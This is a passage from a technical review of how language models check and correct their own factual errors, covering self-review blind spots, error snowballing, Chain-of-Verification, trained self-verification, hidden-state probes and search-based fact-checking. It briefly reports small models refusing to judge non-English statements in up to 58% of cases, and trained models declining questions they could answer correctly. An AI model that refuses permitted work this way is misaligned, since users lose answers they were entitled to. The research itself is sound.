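This blind spot is a good reason to show the checker each statement on its own, in a new session, instead of asking it to continue or review its answer. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes separate review sessions partly for this reason. Many of the methods above work this way, including the basic question in SelfElicit.

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) inserted a wrong claim into a model's own reasoning and asked the model to audit its work. In other versions, they also repeated the claim, word for word, as a user's message, a tool's output or an entry in a memory block. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, at least one of these versions significantly increased how often the model explicitly rejected the claim, by 23 to 93 percentage points.

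On math problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected a false claim in its own reasoning 16.7% of the time, and 70% of the time when the claim also appeared in a memory block. Repeating the claim within the reasoning raised the rate by only 6.7 points, so drawing attention to it was not enough. Warning the model that its earlier thoughts might contain errors lowered the rate to 3.3%. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model needs a specific claim from an outside source that it can name and reject.

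Each combination had only 30 tasks. The researchers chose tasks on which the model had at first left the error uncorrected, so the gains are probably larger than usual. Moving the claim also had little effect on the final answers, because the models often worked out the right answer without mentioning the mistake. This small effect on answers matters less for a self-check, which is meant to give an explicit verdict on each statement.

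How the model is asked may also explain why Zhang and colleagues got much better results than Tsui did with natural errors. They asked directly about the doubtful claim, for example whether Hale had attended a particular university. In Tsui's example, the user states a wrong answer and the model has to object without being asked. The models and errors also differed, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

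Checking in a fresh context can therefore expose many slips, but it doesn't help when the model gives the same false answer in every session.

### How one error leads to the next

GPT-4's false factorization of 9677 was an example of snowballing, where one error leads to another. According to Zhang and colleagues, snowballing is likely when a model gives its answer before its reasons and the question takes more steps than the model can complete before writing its first word. The model then has to guess.

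A model that reasons before answering is less likely to start from a guess, but an error in its reasoning can still lead to more errors. In a question about flight connections, ChatGPT listed three flights from one city when there were only two, then used the invented one in its route. In a separate session, it correctly identified that this flight did not exist. In about 95% of the cases where GPT-4 answered incorrectly after reasoning step by step, its explanation contained a false claim that it could identify as false when asked separately.

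Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, found a similar pattern in long factual answers from Qwen3 models. An unsupported claim was more likely after another unsupported claim than after a supported one. The ratio of the two probabilities rose from 1.08 for the model with 0.6 billion parameters to 1.71 for the one with 8 billion.

The larger model was still more accurate. After a supported claim, the next one was unsupported 74% of the time with the smallest model and 29% with the 8-billion-parameter model. Since an error rate can't exceed 100%, a starting rate of 74% limited the smallest model's ratio to 1.35, so part of the increase is arithmetic. Errors may also cluster because some parts of a topic are harder than others. But Chakrabarti used a stronger model to adjust the word choices between one unsupported claim and the next, and this prevented 21% to 60% of the second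 errors. That supports the view that the first error helps cause the next.

Later errors in a chain are also harder to detect. Unsupported claims that directly followed another unsupported claim were almost four times as common as those that started a chain, but their semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower. A check based on uncertainty is therefore more likely to flag the first error in a chain than the later ones.

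When a model judges statements separately, the original answer is no longer in its context, but a graph of its own reflections can still carry earlier mistakes into later judgments. If the model wrongly accepts that patients can take gliclazide with or without food, its reflection on that statement can later lead it to accept the false claim about skipped meals too.

The way the prompt introduces the reflection may affect how strongly it influences the model. Chen and colleagues also placed wrong claims in the context of problems that models had previously solved. Qwen2.5-72B adopted the claim 83.3% of the time when it appeared in the model's own reasoning, but only 3.3% of the time when it appeared in a memory block. Adding a one-sentence instruction to treat the memory as true raised the memory-block rate to 70%. The model could recalculate the answers to these math problems, but it can't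 recalculate a fact about a drug, so it may be more likely to accept a false reflection about one.

The graph can still stop some of these errors when reflections contradict each other, as happened with the psoriasis drugs. This works best for slips. A model that is guessing has no good basis for choosing between two conflicting reflections, and a model with a stable false belief will probably not produce a conflict at all. The model also reads each reflection before writing the next, so a false one can prevent its own correction.

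A program could look for contradictions more actively by asking about each statement and its opposite. Gorbett and colleagues did this with pairs of models. After they corrected for the models' tendency to answer yes, they found that both models contradicted themselves on between 30% and 78% of the false claims they had both accepted in their written answers, by also accepting the opposite claim. On the rest, at least one model was consistently wrong.

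### Have reasoning models solved the problem?

Models that reason at length before answering mostly lack the blind spot, at least in math and logic. Tsui found it was small or even negative in these models. In a small test by Chen and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 rejected the wrong claim every time, wherever it appeared. Reasoning models often start checking on their own with a word like "wait", so prompting them to check helps less.

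Models still give the same false answer across repeated samples. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analyzed answers to GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. When at least 80% of 50 samples from GPT-4.1, which does not reason at length, agreed on an answer, that answer was wrong 48% of the time. In a smaller test with Claude Opus 4.7, a reasoning model from 2026, at least eight of ten samples agreed on 88% of the questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong.

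The number for Opus 4.7 would probably be lower in normal use. The test had 48 questions, some of which Ding warns may be ambiguous or have the wrong answer marked as correct, and the model was told to answer directly. Its overall accuracy was 58%, far below what leading models usually score on GPQA Diamond. Still, the test suggests that consistency can increase without accuracy. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right slightly more often (63%), and only 20% of its high-agreement answers were wrong.

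Stronger models may also have more trouble fixing their remaining errors. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites a study by Li (2026) in which weaker models corrected a larger share of their own errors than stronger ones did. This could happen if stronger models make fewer careless mistakes, so that a larger share of their remaining errors comes from false beliefs.

When Davidson and colleagues asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash directly about old stock index prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers, the models could recognize the right value for some facts that they could not reliably produce themselves. They did worst on lottery numbers, which few texts mention. Longer reasoning is unlikely to help much with facts like these, because a model cannot work out a winning lottery number it never learned the way it can recalculate a product.

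## Does finding errors lead to a better answer?

Flagging a false statement does not by itself improve an answer. The model still has to correct the statement, delete it or decline to answer, and any of these can also distort or remove true statements. In the gliclazide answer, a good revision would correct the false advice to take the drug "with or without food". But a mistaken flag could lead the model to rewrite the true claim about beta cells and insulin.

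### Repairs minus new errors

The effect of a revision on accuracy is

net gain = share of answers that go from wrong to right − share that go from right to wrong

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, measured both shares for intrinsic self-correction, in which a model revises its answer without outside feedback. One of their tests used multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025, repaired 10.56% of its answers and spoiled 9.32%, a net gain of 1.24 percentage points. These percentages fit 17 repaired and 15 spoiled answers out of 161, so the gain is two questions and could easily be chance.

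The model was also more likely to change a right answer to a wrong one (15 of 55, or 27%) than a wrong answer to a right one (17 of 106, or 16%). Accuracy still rose, but only because the model started with about twice as many wrong answers as right ones. At the same rates, revising would lower the accuracy of a model that started with more than about 37% of its answers right.

This is a problem for long answers, where most sentences are often true. In medical answers, SelfElicit could raise about five false alarms for every error it finds, as estimated earlier. If a model then corrected half of those errors, the answer would end up with fewer errors only if the model spoiled fewer than one in ten of the true sentences that SelfElicit had flagged.

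### Chain-of-Verification

An early method for revising long answers came from Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*. It uses one model for everything:

1. The model drafts an answer.
2. It reads the draft and writes questions that would test the facts in it.
3. It answers those questions.
4. It rewrites the draft using the questions and answers.

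In one example, a user asks for politicians born in New York, and the model's draft includes Hillary Clinton. The model then answers "Chicago" to a separate question about where she was born, and its final list leaves her out.

In the simplest version, called joint, the model writes the questions and answers together, with the draft still in its context. Dhuliawala and colleagues expected it to copy errors from the draft into its answers, so in the factored version the model answers each question in a separate prompt that contains neither the draft nor the other answers. This also partly avoids models' tendency to miss errors in their own replies. A third version, factor+revise, adds a prompt for each question in which the model compares its new answer with the draft before rewriting anything.

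The researchers tested the method on biographies by Llama 65B, an open model from 2023. An automatic checker estimated the share of their statements that Wikipedia supports. Multiplying that share by the average number of statements gives the approximate counts in the last two columns.

| Version | Supported | Statements | Supported statements | Unsupported statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 55.9% | 16.6 | 9.3 | 7.3 |
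| Joint | 60.8% | 12.8 | 7.8 | 5.0 |
| Factored | 63.7% | 11.7 | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| Factor+revise | 71.4% | 12.3 | 8.8 | 3.5 |

The best version removed about half of the unsupported statements and lost only about 0.5 supported statements per biography, so the score rose because the biographies contained fewer errors. Shorter text alone probably doesn't explain the improvement. When the researchers cut biographies written by another model, Llama 2 70B Chat, to ten sentences, its score rose only from 41.3% to 42.7%.

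The method lost more on lists. For 56 questions like the one about politicians, the average draft had 0.59 right names and 2.95 wrong ones. When the model revised without seeing the draft, the average answer had 0.38 right and 0.68 wrong, so more than a third of the right names were gone. The clearest evidence of repair comes from questions with several short answers, where precision rose from 0.40 to 0.50 and the share of correct answers that the model found rose from 0.38 to 0.46.

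Dhuliawala and colleagues explain the gains by noting that the model answered about 70% of the individual questions correctly, while only about 17% of the names in its lists were right. But recalling where a given politician was born is easier than thinking of politicians born in a given city. For a statement like "Gliclazide belongs to the sulfonylureas", answering the test question requires the same fact that the model needed to write the statement, so the advantage could be much smaller.

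Open questions also led to slightly higher precision than yes-or-no questions on a harder set of lists (0.22 versus 0.19). In examples, ChatGPT tended to agree with the fact stated in a yes-or-no question whether or not it was right. The difference is small and comes from only 55 lists, but it is a reason to be cautious about checks like SelfElicit that ask whether a given statement is true.

The comparison step can introduce errors too. Dhuliawala and colleagues illustrate this step with a draft that mentions the US annexation of Texas in 1845. The model generates the question of when Texas seceded from Mexico, answers 1836, and is then supposed to detect an inconsistency. Both dates are right, because Texas was independent for the nine years in between, so a model that followed this example would change a true statement.

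The method also can't correct an error when the model lacks the right information. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that, without external data, Chain-of-Verification may confirm wrong answers. This is to be expected when the model gives the same false answer each time it is asked.

### Gains that depended on the correct answers

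Several early papers reported that models could greatly improve their reasoning by reviewing it. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that some of these gains relied on information that a real user wouldn't have. In those experiments, a program compared each answer with the correct one and stopped the revision as soon as they matched. Revision could never turn a right answer into a wrong one, so the second term in the formula for net gain was always zero.

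Huang and colleagues repeated the tests with and without this help. The table gives accuracy in percent, with up to two rounds of revision.

| Model and test | First answer | Program stops at the right answer | Model decides whether to change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school math | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, school math | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
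| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |

Even random guessing would look like successful self-correction in the middle column. The common-sense questions have five options, so if GPT-3.5 had picked a new option at random after each wrong answer, it would have found the right one within two tries half the time. Its accuracy would have risen from 75.8% to 87.9%, almost as high as the reported 89.7%.

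Without access to the correct answers, GPT-3.5 kept about three quarters of its math answers. When it did change one, it more often made a right answer wrong than corrected a wrong one. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models could not judge whether their reasoning was correct. On the common-sense questions, the wrong options often seem somewhat relevant, and the request to review an answer may have led the model to choose one of them.

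Poor first prompts also inflated gains. In one test, models had to write text containing a given set of words. An earlier revision method had raised the score from 44.0% to 67.0%, but its feedback prompt explained the task better than its first prompt. When Huang and colleagues put the full instructions in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8% on its first attempt, and the same method lowered the score to 75.1%.

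Revision also takes extra computation, which could be used in other ways. The researchers had three copies of a chatbot criticize each other's math solutions over two rounds, for a total of nine responses. This gave 83.0% accuracy, compared with 88.2% for a majority vote over nine independent answers.

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed research up to May 2024 and found the same faults in other studies. One method told the model whether its answer matched the correct one. Self-Refine used examples with wrong labels in some of its first prompts but examples with correct labels in its revision prompts. In studies of harmful text, researchers asked for harmless content only at the revision stage. The survey found no major study in which a model reliably improved its answers to general tasks under fair conditions just by prompting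 itself for feedback.

According to Kamoi and colleagues, models can usually revise an answer well if they get reliable feedback, so the hard part is producing that feedback. They make an exception for tasks where checking is much easier than answering, and give Chain-of-Verification as an example because the model can check each name in a list separately. A long answer also splits into parts, but the exception only applies if each part is easier to check than to write, which isn't true of many statements in a biography.

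### Do neutral prompts solve the problem?

Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, argue that the wording of the prompts caused much of the damage. In their example, GPT-3.5 correctly answers that you can find a snake in tall grass in a field. When told to "find problems" with this answer and improve it, the model responds that snakes also live in other places and changes its answer to "tropical forest". When asked neutrally to verify the answer, it keeps the original one.

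They recommend neutral prompts and no randomness. Under these conditions, GPT-3.5's accuracy on common-sense questions rose from 75.92% to 76.49% at best. If they used the same 1,221 questions as Huang and colleagues, that is seven more correct answers. When the model gave its first answer without reasoning and then judged it before explaining why, accuracy fell from 75.35% to 74.77%.

So neutral prompts can prevent a collapse like the one to 41.8%, but the evidence that they improve answers is weak. Huang and colleagues had also tried a fairly neutral prompt with GPT-4 Turbo, again without randomness, telling the model to assume that the answer "could be either correct or incorrect". Accuracy on 200 common-sense questions still fell from 84.0% to 81.5% after one round and was 83.0% after two.

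### Revision helps most when answers are easy to verify

The 2026 tests by Stav and colleagues are more favorable to self-correction. Five newer models tried to correct their answers without being given the right ones, and accuracy or game scores improved in most cases. For three of the models, the table shows the percentage of all answers that were repaired minus the percentage that were spoiled.

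| Test | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical formulas | 17.9 − 0.0 = +17.9 | 14.5 − 0.4 = +14.1 | 3.0 − 0.0 = +3.0 |
| Reasoning, multiple choice | 12.75 − 13.25 = −0.5 | 7.0 − 3.25 = +3.75 | 4.0 − 2.93 = +1.07 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11.0 − 8.5 = +2.5 | 15.0 − 8.5 = +6.5 | 10.56 − 9.32 = +1.24 |

(The Gemini results come from Gemini 3 Pro in the first two rows and Gemini 2.5 Pro in the third.)

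The logical formulas consist of many short conditions on a set of variables, and the model has to make each variable true or false so that every condition holds. Finding such a combination is hard, but the model can check one just by going through the conditions. This may be why revision spoiled almost no right answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, nothing in the question confirms that an answer is right, and the models spoiled about as many answers as they corrected, or somewhat fewer.

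Stav and colleagues found a similar pattern across the 23 kinds of task in their reasoning test. Two other models rated how easy each kind was to verify, and revision tended to improve accuracy more on those rated easier (a rank correlation of 0.65). It raised accuracy by 16.2 points on logic puzzles, but lowered it by 2.5 points on sports questions and 4.3 on movie recommendations, which were both rated low for verifiability and for the amount of reasoning required.

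Some of the improvement may come from extra reasoning rather than finding errors. For the open-ended reasoning questions, the first prompt asked the model for an exact short answer, while the revision prompt told it to reason first and then answer. Stav and colleagues checked that the revision prompts gave no new information about the task, but they did not test a first prompt that asked for more reasoning, or a majority vote with the same amount of computation.

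A model can also revise too much. In a word-association game, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in 98.7% of turns, and its score fell from 0.990 to 0.889. A model that replaces nearly every answer is probably not distinguishing good answers from bad ones.

Stav and colleagues did not test long-form writing, but their results suggest that revision would help with errors in a long answer that a model can detect from the text itself, such as a total that doesn't match its parts or conflicting advice. The sports questions are probably a closer comparison for an isolated fact, like the date of a trial.

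### Correcting the flagged statements

A program can give a model a list of the parts of an answer that a check has flagged, instead of asking it to look for problems in general. Sawczyn and colleagues tried this on the GPT-3 biographies, using the sampling checks described earlier. GPT-4o received each biography with a list of flagged facts, a list of flagged sentences, or no list. It could correct each sentence, leave it unchanged or decline. GPT-4o then judged the results against Wikipedia.

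| What GPT-4o received | Factual sentences | Non-factual | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biography only | 0.23 | 0.74 | 0.04 |
| Flagged sentences | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| Flagged facts | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.05 |

Naming the false facts raised the factual share by 35.5% in relative terms (about eight percentage points), compared with 10.6% (about two points) for naming sentences. Naming facts probably helps because it shows the model which part of a sentence to change. But the two lists came from different checks, FactSelfCheck and SelfCheckGPT, with thresholds that the researchers chose on the same data, so this is not a clean comparison of naming facts with naming sentences.

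Even when GPT-4o was given the flagged facts, 64% of the sentences remained non-factual. Missing knowledge limited the corrections more than missed errors did, because GPT-4o had to replace each false detail from memory and may know little about many of the people in the biographies.

The experiment also doesn't show whether revision improved the biographies, because the first row of the table is already a revised version. Human annotators found about 27% of GPT-3's original sentences free of errors, which is between the factual shares in the second and third rows. The annotators used a different standard from GPT-4o, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. The results may not carry over to a model that corrects its own work, because GPT-3 wrote the text, Llama 3.1 flagged it and GPT-4o revised it.

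### Deleting the doubtful statements

A program can revise an answer without new facts by removing low-confidence statements and having a model rewrite the answer from the rest. Jiang and colleagues proposed this method, and Bouchard and colleagues tested it with five models. For biographies by Gemini 2.5 Flash, removing the half of the statements with the lowest confidence scores raised accuracy from 0.72 to about 0.90.

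This improvement has a price. In an answer of 20 statements, the numbers work out as follows:

| | True | False | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answer | 14.4 | 5.6 | 20 |
| Kept | 9.0 | 1.0 | 10 |
| Deleted | 5.4 | 4.6 | 10 |

The filter removes most of the false statements, but more than half of what it deletes is true. It is still far better than deleting ten statements at random, which would remove 7.2 true statements and only 2.8 false ones. Deletion neither repairs false statements nor adds new errors, and it raises accuracy only because the measure ignores omissions.

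Which statements are removed can matter more than how many. With the invented scores for the gliclazide answer, dropping the five most doubtful statements would remove all three false ones and raise accuracy from 0.7 to 1, but it would also remove the correct advice to take the drug with food. One of the false statements is that gliclazide can't cause low blood glucose, and removing it would still leave the answer without a warning about that risk.

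The threshold could be less strict, and the right choice depends on how the answer will be used. Someone compiling a list of facts might accept losing five true statements to remove nearly five false ones. A patient who needs to know how to take a drug might be better off with an answer that keeps the doubtful statements and marks them as uncertain, so they could ask a pharmacist about them.

### Training a model to check itself

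All of these methods add steps after the model has written its answer. Kamoi and colleagues found better evidence for self-correction in models that had received extra training for it, often with more than 100,000 examples. A more recent method, VeriFY, trains a model to check its answer before showing it to the user. Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, created the training examples in these steps:

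1. The model answers a factual question.
2. A stronger model writes a related question that tests the answer.
3. The original model answers the related question without seeing its first answer.
4. It answers the original question again, this time with the related question and answer in view.
5. The stronger model judges whether the two answers to the original question agree.
6. If they agree, the example ends with the answer. Otherwise it ends with a statement that the model doesn't know.

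The related question can rephrase the original or approach it from another direction. For example, if the model answered that Toronto is the capital of Canada, the related question might be "Which city is the seat of Canada's national government?"

Many of these examples contain false answers, and ordinary training would teach the model to repeat them. Altinisik and colleagues therefore left the false parts in the text the model reads but did not train it to write them. In a stricter version, called span masking, they did not train it to write anything up to and including the last false answer. The model then learns mainly from the later steps, such as the judgment that two answers disagree.

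The researchers trained eight open models with 2 to 12 billion parameters on trivia questions. The table gives results for Gemma 2 9B with span masking, as percentages of new trivia questions.

| Version | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 77.0 | 22.0 | 0.9 |
| Trained to decline questions it had answered wrongly | 64.3 | 6.9 | 28.8 |
| Declines when sampled answers disagree | 74.0 | 11.3 | 14.6 |
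| VeriFY | 74.7 | 10.0 | 15.3 |

VeriFY cut wrong answers by more than half and right answers by only 2.3 percentage points. Coverage, the share of questions that the model attempts, fell from 99.1% to 84.7%. Comparing sampled answers gave nearly the same result for this model and needs no special training, but it requires generating several answers to every question. The comparison method also worked very poorly with some smaller models. With Qwen2.5 3B, it reduced right answers from 55.5% to 14.8%, while VeriFY reduced them only to 52.2%.

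The improvement comes mainly from the model declining to answer, even when the check has found the right answer. In one training example, the model first names Dwight Eisenhower as president when the first *Peanuts* comic strip appeared in 1950. After the related question, it correctly changes this to Harry Truman. But because the two answers disagree, the example ends with the model declining to answer. This rule is cautious because the disagreement doesn't show which answer is right, but in this case it discards the correct one.

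A model also has to learn from its own mistakes when to decline a question. Gemma 2 9B declined only about 1.5% of the questions after training on examples that a Qwen model had produced, probably because those examples reflected the limits of the Qwen model's knowledge rather than Gemma's.

The losses were larger on other kinds of questions. On HotpotQA, where questions require combining several facts, training reduced the Gemma model's wrong answers from 46.7% to 25.9%, but it also reduced right answers from 37.0% to 30.8% and coverage from 83.7% to 56.6%. The trained model declined to answer 18% of the questions that the original model had answered correctly.

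Altinisik and colleagues tested only short factual questions. In a long answer, the closest equivalent to declining a question would be to leave out doubtful statements and still write the rest. This would involve the same trade-off as deletion, though a model trained this way might avoid writing some of the false statements in the first place.

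## When is a search or a look at the model's internal states better?

All the checks so far depend on what a model writes. A search can supply facts that the model never learned. A detector can also use the model's internal states, which are the numbers the model computes while processing a text. These may reveal errors that don't show up in the model's written verdict.

Asking the model for a verdict requires only a prompt, so it works with any chatbot. Reading internal states requires access to them, which most commercial chatbots don't provide, and usually a set of labeled statements to train the detector. Searching requires a search engine or a document collection, plus a model to judge the results.

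The three methods also differ in speed. Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval*, timed them with an 8-billion-parameter model. Their internal detector, INTRA, took 56 milliseconds per statement, asking the model took 250, and asking it with search results took 950. Search took about 17 times as long as INTRA, which they round to 20. SelfElicit and sampling methods need more model calls than the single question in this test.

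### Asking, reading and searching in one test

Vazhentsev and colleagues compared 18 methods on nine datasets of single statements, using three small models. When they asked a model for a verdict, they gave it ten examples and had it write a short explanation before answering True or False. For the search version, they added five Google snippets to the prompt.

INTRA works as follows:

1. The model reads the statement once. At each layer of its network, it produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token.
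2. For each layer in the middle of the network, INTRA takes a weighted average of the hidden states, using weights it learned in training.
3. A simple classifier converts each average into a probability that the statement is true.
4. INTRA puts these probabilities on a common scale and combines them.

The final score is

score = b + sum of βₗ × q(pₗ) over the middle layers

where pₗ is the probability from layer l, q puts it on the common scale, and training sets the weights βₗ and the constant b. With Llama 3.1 8B, the middle layers gave an AUROC of 0.777, compared with 0.653 for the first layers and 0.680 for the last.

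Averaged over the three models and nine datasets, AUROC was 0.720 for asking the model, 0.733 for INTRA and 0.775 for asking with search results. GPT-4.1, a much larger model, reached 0.840 without search. So switching to a stronger model helped more than giving a small one search results, though the comparison doesn't include GPT-4.1 with search.

The averages hide large differences between datasets. The table gives AUROC, with Llama 3.1 8B in the first three columns of scores.

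| Statements | Asking | INTRA | Asking with search | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers, rare to famous subjects (PopQA) | 0.728 | 0.893 | 0.728 | 0.847 |
| From long answers, little-known subjects | 0.738 | 0.735 | 0.710 | 0.818 |
| From long answers, popular subjects | 0.728 | 0.664 | 0.727 | 0.870 |
| Real-world claims (AVeriTeC) | 0.629 | 0.667 | 0.744 | 0.767 |
| Claims in 25 languages (X-Fact) | 0.519 | 0.571 | 0.733 | 0.628 |
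| Average of four sets of simple statements | 0.845 | 0.865 | 0.838 | 0.907 |

With Llama, search helped only on AVeriTeC and X-Fact. On the other seven datasets, it did the same as or slightly worse than asking the model alone. Professional fact-checkers had already examined many of the claims in AVeriTeC and X-Fact, so Google may have returned their published verdicts, which don't exist for an answer that a chatbot has just written.

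When asked to judge non-English statements from X-Fact, the small models refused, or did something similar, in up to 58% of cases. INTRA always produces a score, but it did only a little better than guessing on this set. With search results, Llama outperformed even GPT-4.1.

INTRA looks strongest on rare subjects. Vazhentsev and colleagues grouped the PopQA statements by how often people view the subject's Wikipedia page, and INTRA had the highest AUROC in every group. Asking did best relative to the other methods on the rarest subjects, where methods based on token probabilities did badly. But INTRA's training data included other statements from PopQA. Without that dataset, INTRA's lead over asking with Llama shrinks from 0.030 to 0.013, and search moves about 0.02 ahead of INTRA.

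On the two sets of statements from long answers, which matter most for this report, asking Llama did at least as well as INTRA.

### Probes that read a long answer as the model writes it

INTRA may have done poorly on long answers because it was trained on short ones. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* describes probes trained mostly on long answers. The probes are meant to detect invented names, dates, citations and similar details, which the paper calls entities.

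To create the training data, the researchers had several models write long answers. Claude 4 Sonnet then marked the entities in each answer, searched the web for them and labeled each one as supported, not supported or impossible to settle. Entities with either of the last two labels count as hallucinated.

The simplest probe is linear. For each token i, it reads the hidden state hᵢ from a layer near the end of the network and computes

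pᵢ = σ(w · hᵢ + b)

where σ converts any number into a probability, and training sets w and b. An entity gets the highest score of any of its tokens, because in a phrase like "born in 2002" only the last digits may be wrong. The probe uses numbers that the model computes anyway, so it adds almost no work and can flag an entity while the model is still writing. A stronger version, the LoRA probe, also trains small additions to the model itself.

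The table gives AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B, with semantic entropy for comparison.

| Answers | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, general topics (LongFact) | 0.714 | 0.867 | 0.905 |
| Long, medical, none in training (HealthBench) | 0.604 | 0.873 | 0.906 |
| Short trivia answers | 0.810 | 0.948 | 0.983 |

Results with the 8-billion-parameter Llama were similar, with AUROCs of 0.894 and 0.896 for the LoRA probe on the two long sets. But a probe with a good AUROC still makes many errors. On LongFact, the larger model's LoRA probe detects 72% of the hallucinated entities at a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of the supported ones.

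The labels are also imperfect. When the researchers inserted 904 errors into accurate texts, the labeling procedure found 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. The procedure labels an entity as hallucinated when Claude can neither confirm nor refute it, so a probe trained on these labels may partly learn to flag obscure details.

In the gliclazide answer, the 1991 trial in Lyon is the kind of detail these probes are meant to detect. The false advice to take the drug with or without food is harder for them to catch, because it contains no invented name or date. The researchers acknowledge this limit, noting that many errors state a false relation between real things.

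The probes can run on a different model from the one that wrote the answer. Probes on five open models lost only about 0.02 to 0.04 AUROC when they checked text from one of the other models. An open model could therefore screen answers from a closed chatbot, although this would take an extra pass over the whole text.

Training data made a bigger difference. Probes trained only on short answers stayed about 0.10 behind on long ones, no matter how many short examples they had. This supports the explanation for INTRA's weak results on statements from long answers. It also means that anyone using a probe needs labeled text similar to the text it will check.

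### Asking the same models directly

In an appendix, *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* tests whether asking the model could replace the probes. After the model wrote an answer, the researchers quoted one sentence from it and asked, in the same conversation, whether that sentence contained a hallucination. The model had to reply Yes or No.

| Model | Short trivia answers | Long answers |
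|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, range of AUROC | 0.81–0.89 | 0.58–0.68 |
| Better of the two | 70B | 70B |

The larger model did substantially better, but it still did far worse than the probes on long answers. Training the models to answer this question improved their results only slightly. The researchers suggest that long answers are harder because they contain many facts and their sentences depend on context.

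Unlike a single direct question, an iterative check like SelfElicit judges each statement outside the original conversation. This separation might help, because models often overlook errors in their own replies. However, the researchers tried several formats and found that asking in the same conversation worked best.

It is also unclear whether an iterative check would close the gap between the direct question and the probes, which is about 0.2 AUROC or more. In tests by Liu and colleagues, SelfElicit usually improved on a plain question by less than 0.07 AUROC for sentences, but those tests used different models and texts and did not include probes.

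### How EAVer avoids repeated searches

The usual search-based checker splits an answer into statements and searches for each one separately. If ten statements concern gliclazide, it may retrieve the same pages about the drug ten times. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *EAVer*, instead train one model to organize the statements, decide when to search and judge the results:

1. The model lists the statements and gives each one a main entity and a confidence of high, medium or low.
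2. It groups statements that share an entity.
3. If its confidence in every statement in a group is high, it judges the group without searching.
4. Otherwise it searches for evidence about the whole group and summarizes the results in a short memo.
5. It judges each statement. The memos stay in its context, so it can use them again for later statements.

The model learned this from 1,447 worked examples by Claude Opus 4.8, which knew the correct labels when it wrote them.

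The table shows results on FaStFact-Bench, a set of human-labeled long answers that EAVer did not train on. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported statements. The last column gives the share of unsupported statements that the checker wrongly accepts. The number of searches is an average over this set and a second one.

| Checker | Searches per answer | Macro-F1 | Unsupported statements accepted |
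|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no search | 0 | 54.3% | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no search | 0 | 72.2% | 42.1% |
| SAFE, searches for each statement | 106.9 | 62.1% | 65.6% |
| VeriFastScore, searches for each sentence | 15.6 | 65.0% | 36.3% |
| EAVer, based on Qwen3-8B | 3.1 | 74.1% | 35.9% |

With EAVer, a model that had accepted almost every statement became the best checker in the table, using a fifth as many searches as VeriFastScore. But Claude Opus 4.8 scored within two points of EAVer without searching. EAVer also still accepted more than a third of the unsupported statements.

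The comparison with the older checkers is less reliable because the checkers' scores cover partly different statements. A statement counts only if its wording is similar enough to one on the human list, and SAFE and VeriFastScore split these answers into statements quite differently from the annotators.

Zheng and colleagues also tested EAVer with parts removed. Without memos, it made 5.7 searches per answer on FaStFact-Bench instead of 4.1, and 7.4% of the links it retrieved were repeats instead of 0.3%. Without grouping, it made 6.4 searches and processed almost twice as much text.

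### Errors that search brings in

A search-based checker can fail to find the evidence, or find it and misjudge it. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) separated these failures by having a 9-billion-parameter model check 293 claims twice. The model first searched small collections of passages that human annotators had selected as evidence, then full collections of millions of passages from Wikipedia or the web.

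With the small collections, one search returned all the necessary evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. Yet accuracy was only 65% to 81%, depending on the dataset. For the false claim that Labor Day is incapable of honoring workers' contributions, the model found the right sentence and correctly explained that it refuted the claim, but then gave the verdict "supported". Because no passage supported this verdict, a safety rule changed it to "not enough information", which was also wrong.

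With the full collections, accuracy fell by a further 17 to 29 percentage points. Letting the model plan follow-up searches did not recover the loss. In the small collections, this planning took two to nine times as many model calls without a consistent gain. The researchers used these claims while developing the system, so these figures may not hold for new claims.

Medical answers are even harder to check by search. In *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?*, Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested search-based checking on chatbot answers about mental health and pregnancy in which clinicians had marked the errors. With GPT-5.4 as the judge and the best of four retrieval methods, the checker refuted only 25.6% of the errors. With live Google searches instead of a fixed medical collection, it refuted 17.4%. More reasoning by GPT-5.4 didn't help.

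Also flagging statements with missing or conflicting evidence raised the share of errors caught to 55.8%, but more than half of all flags were then false alarms.

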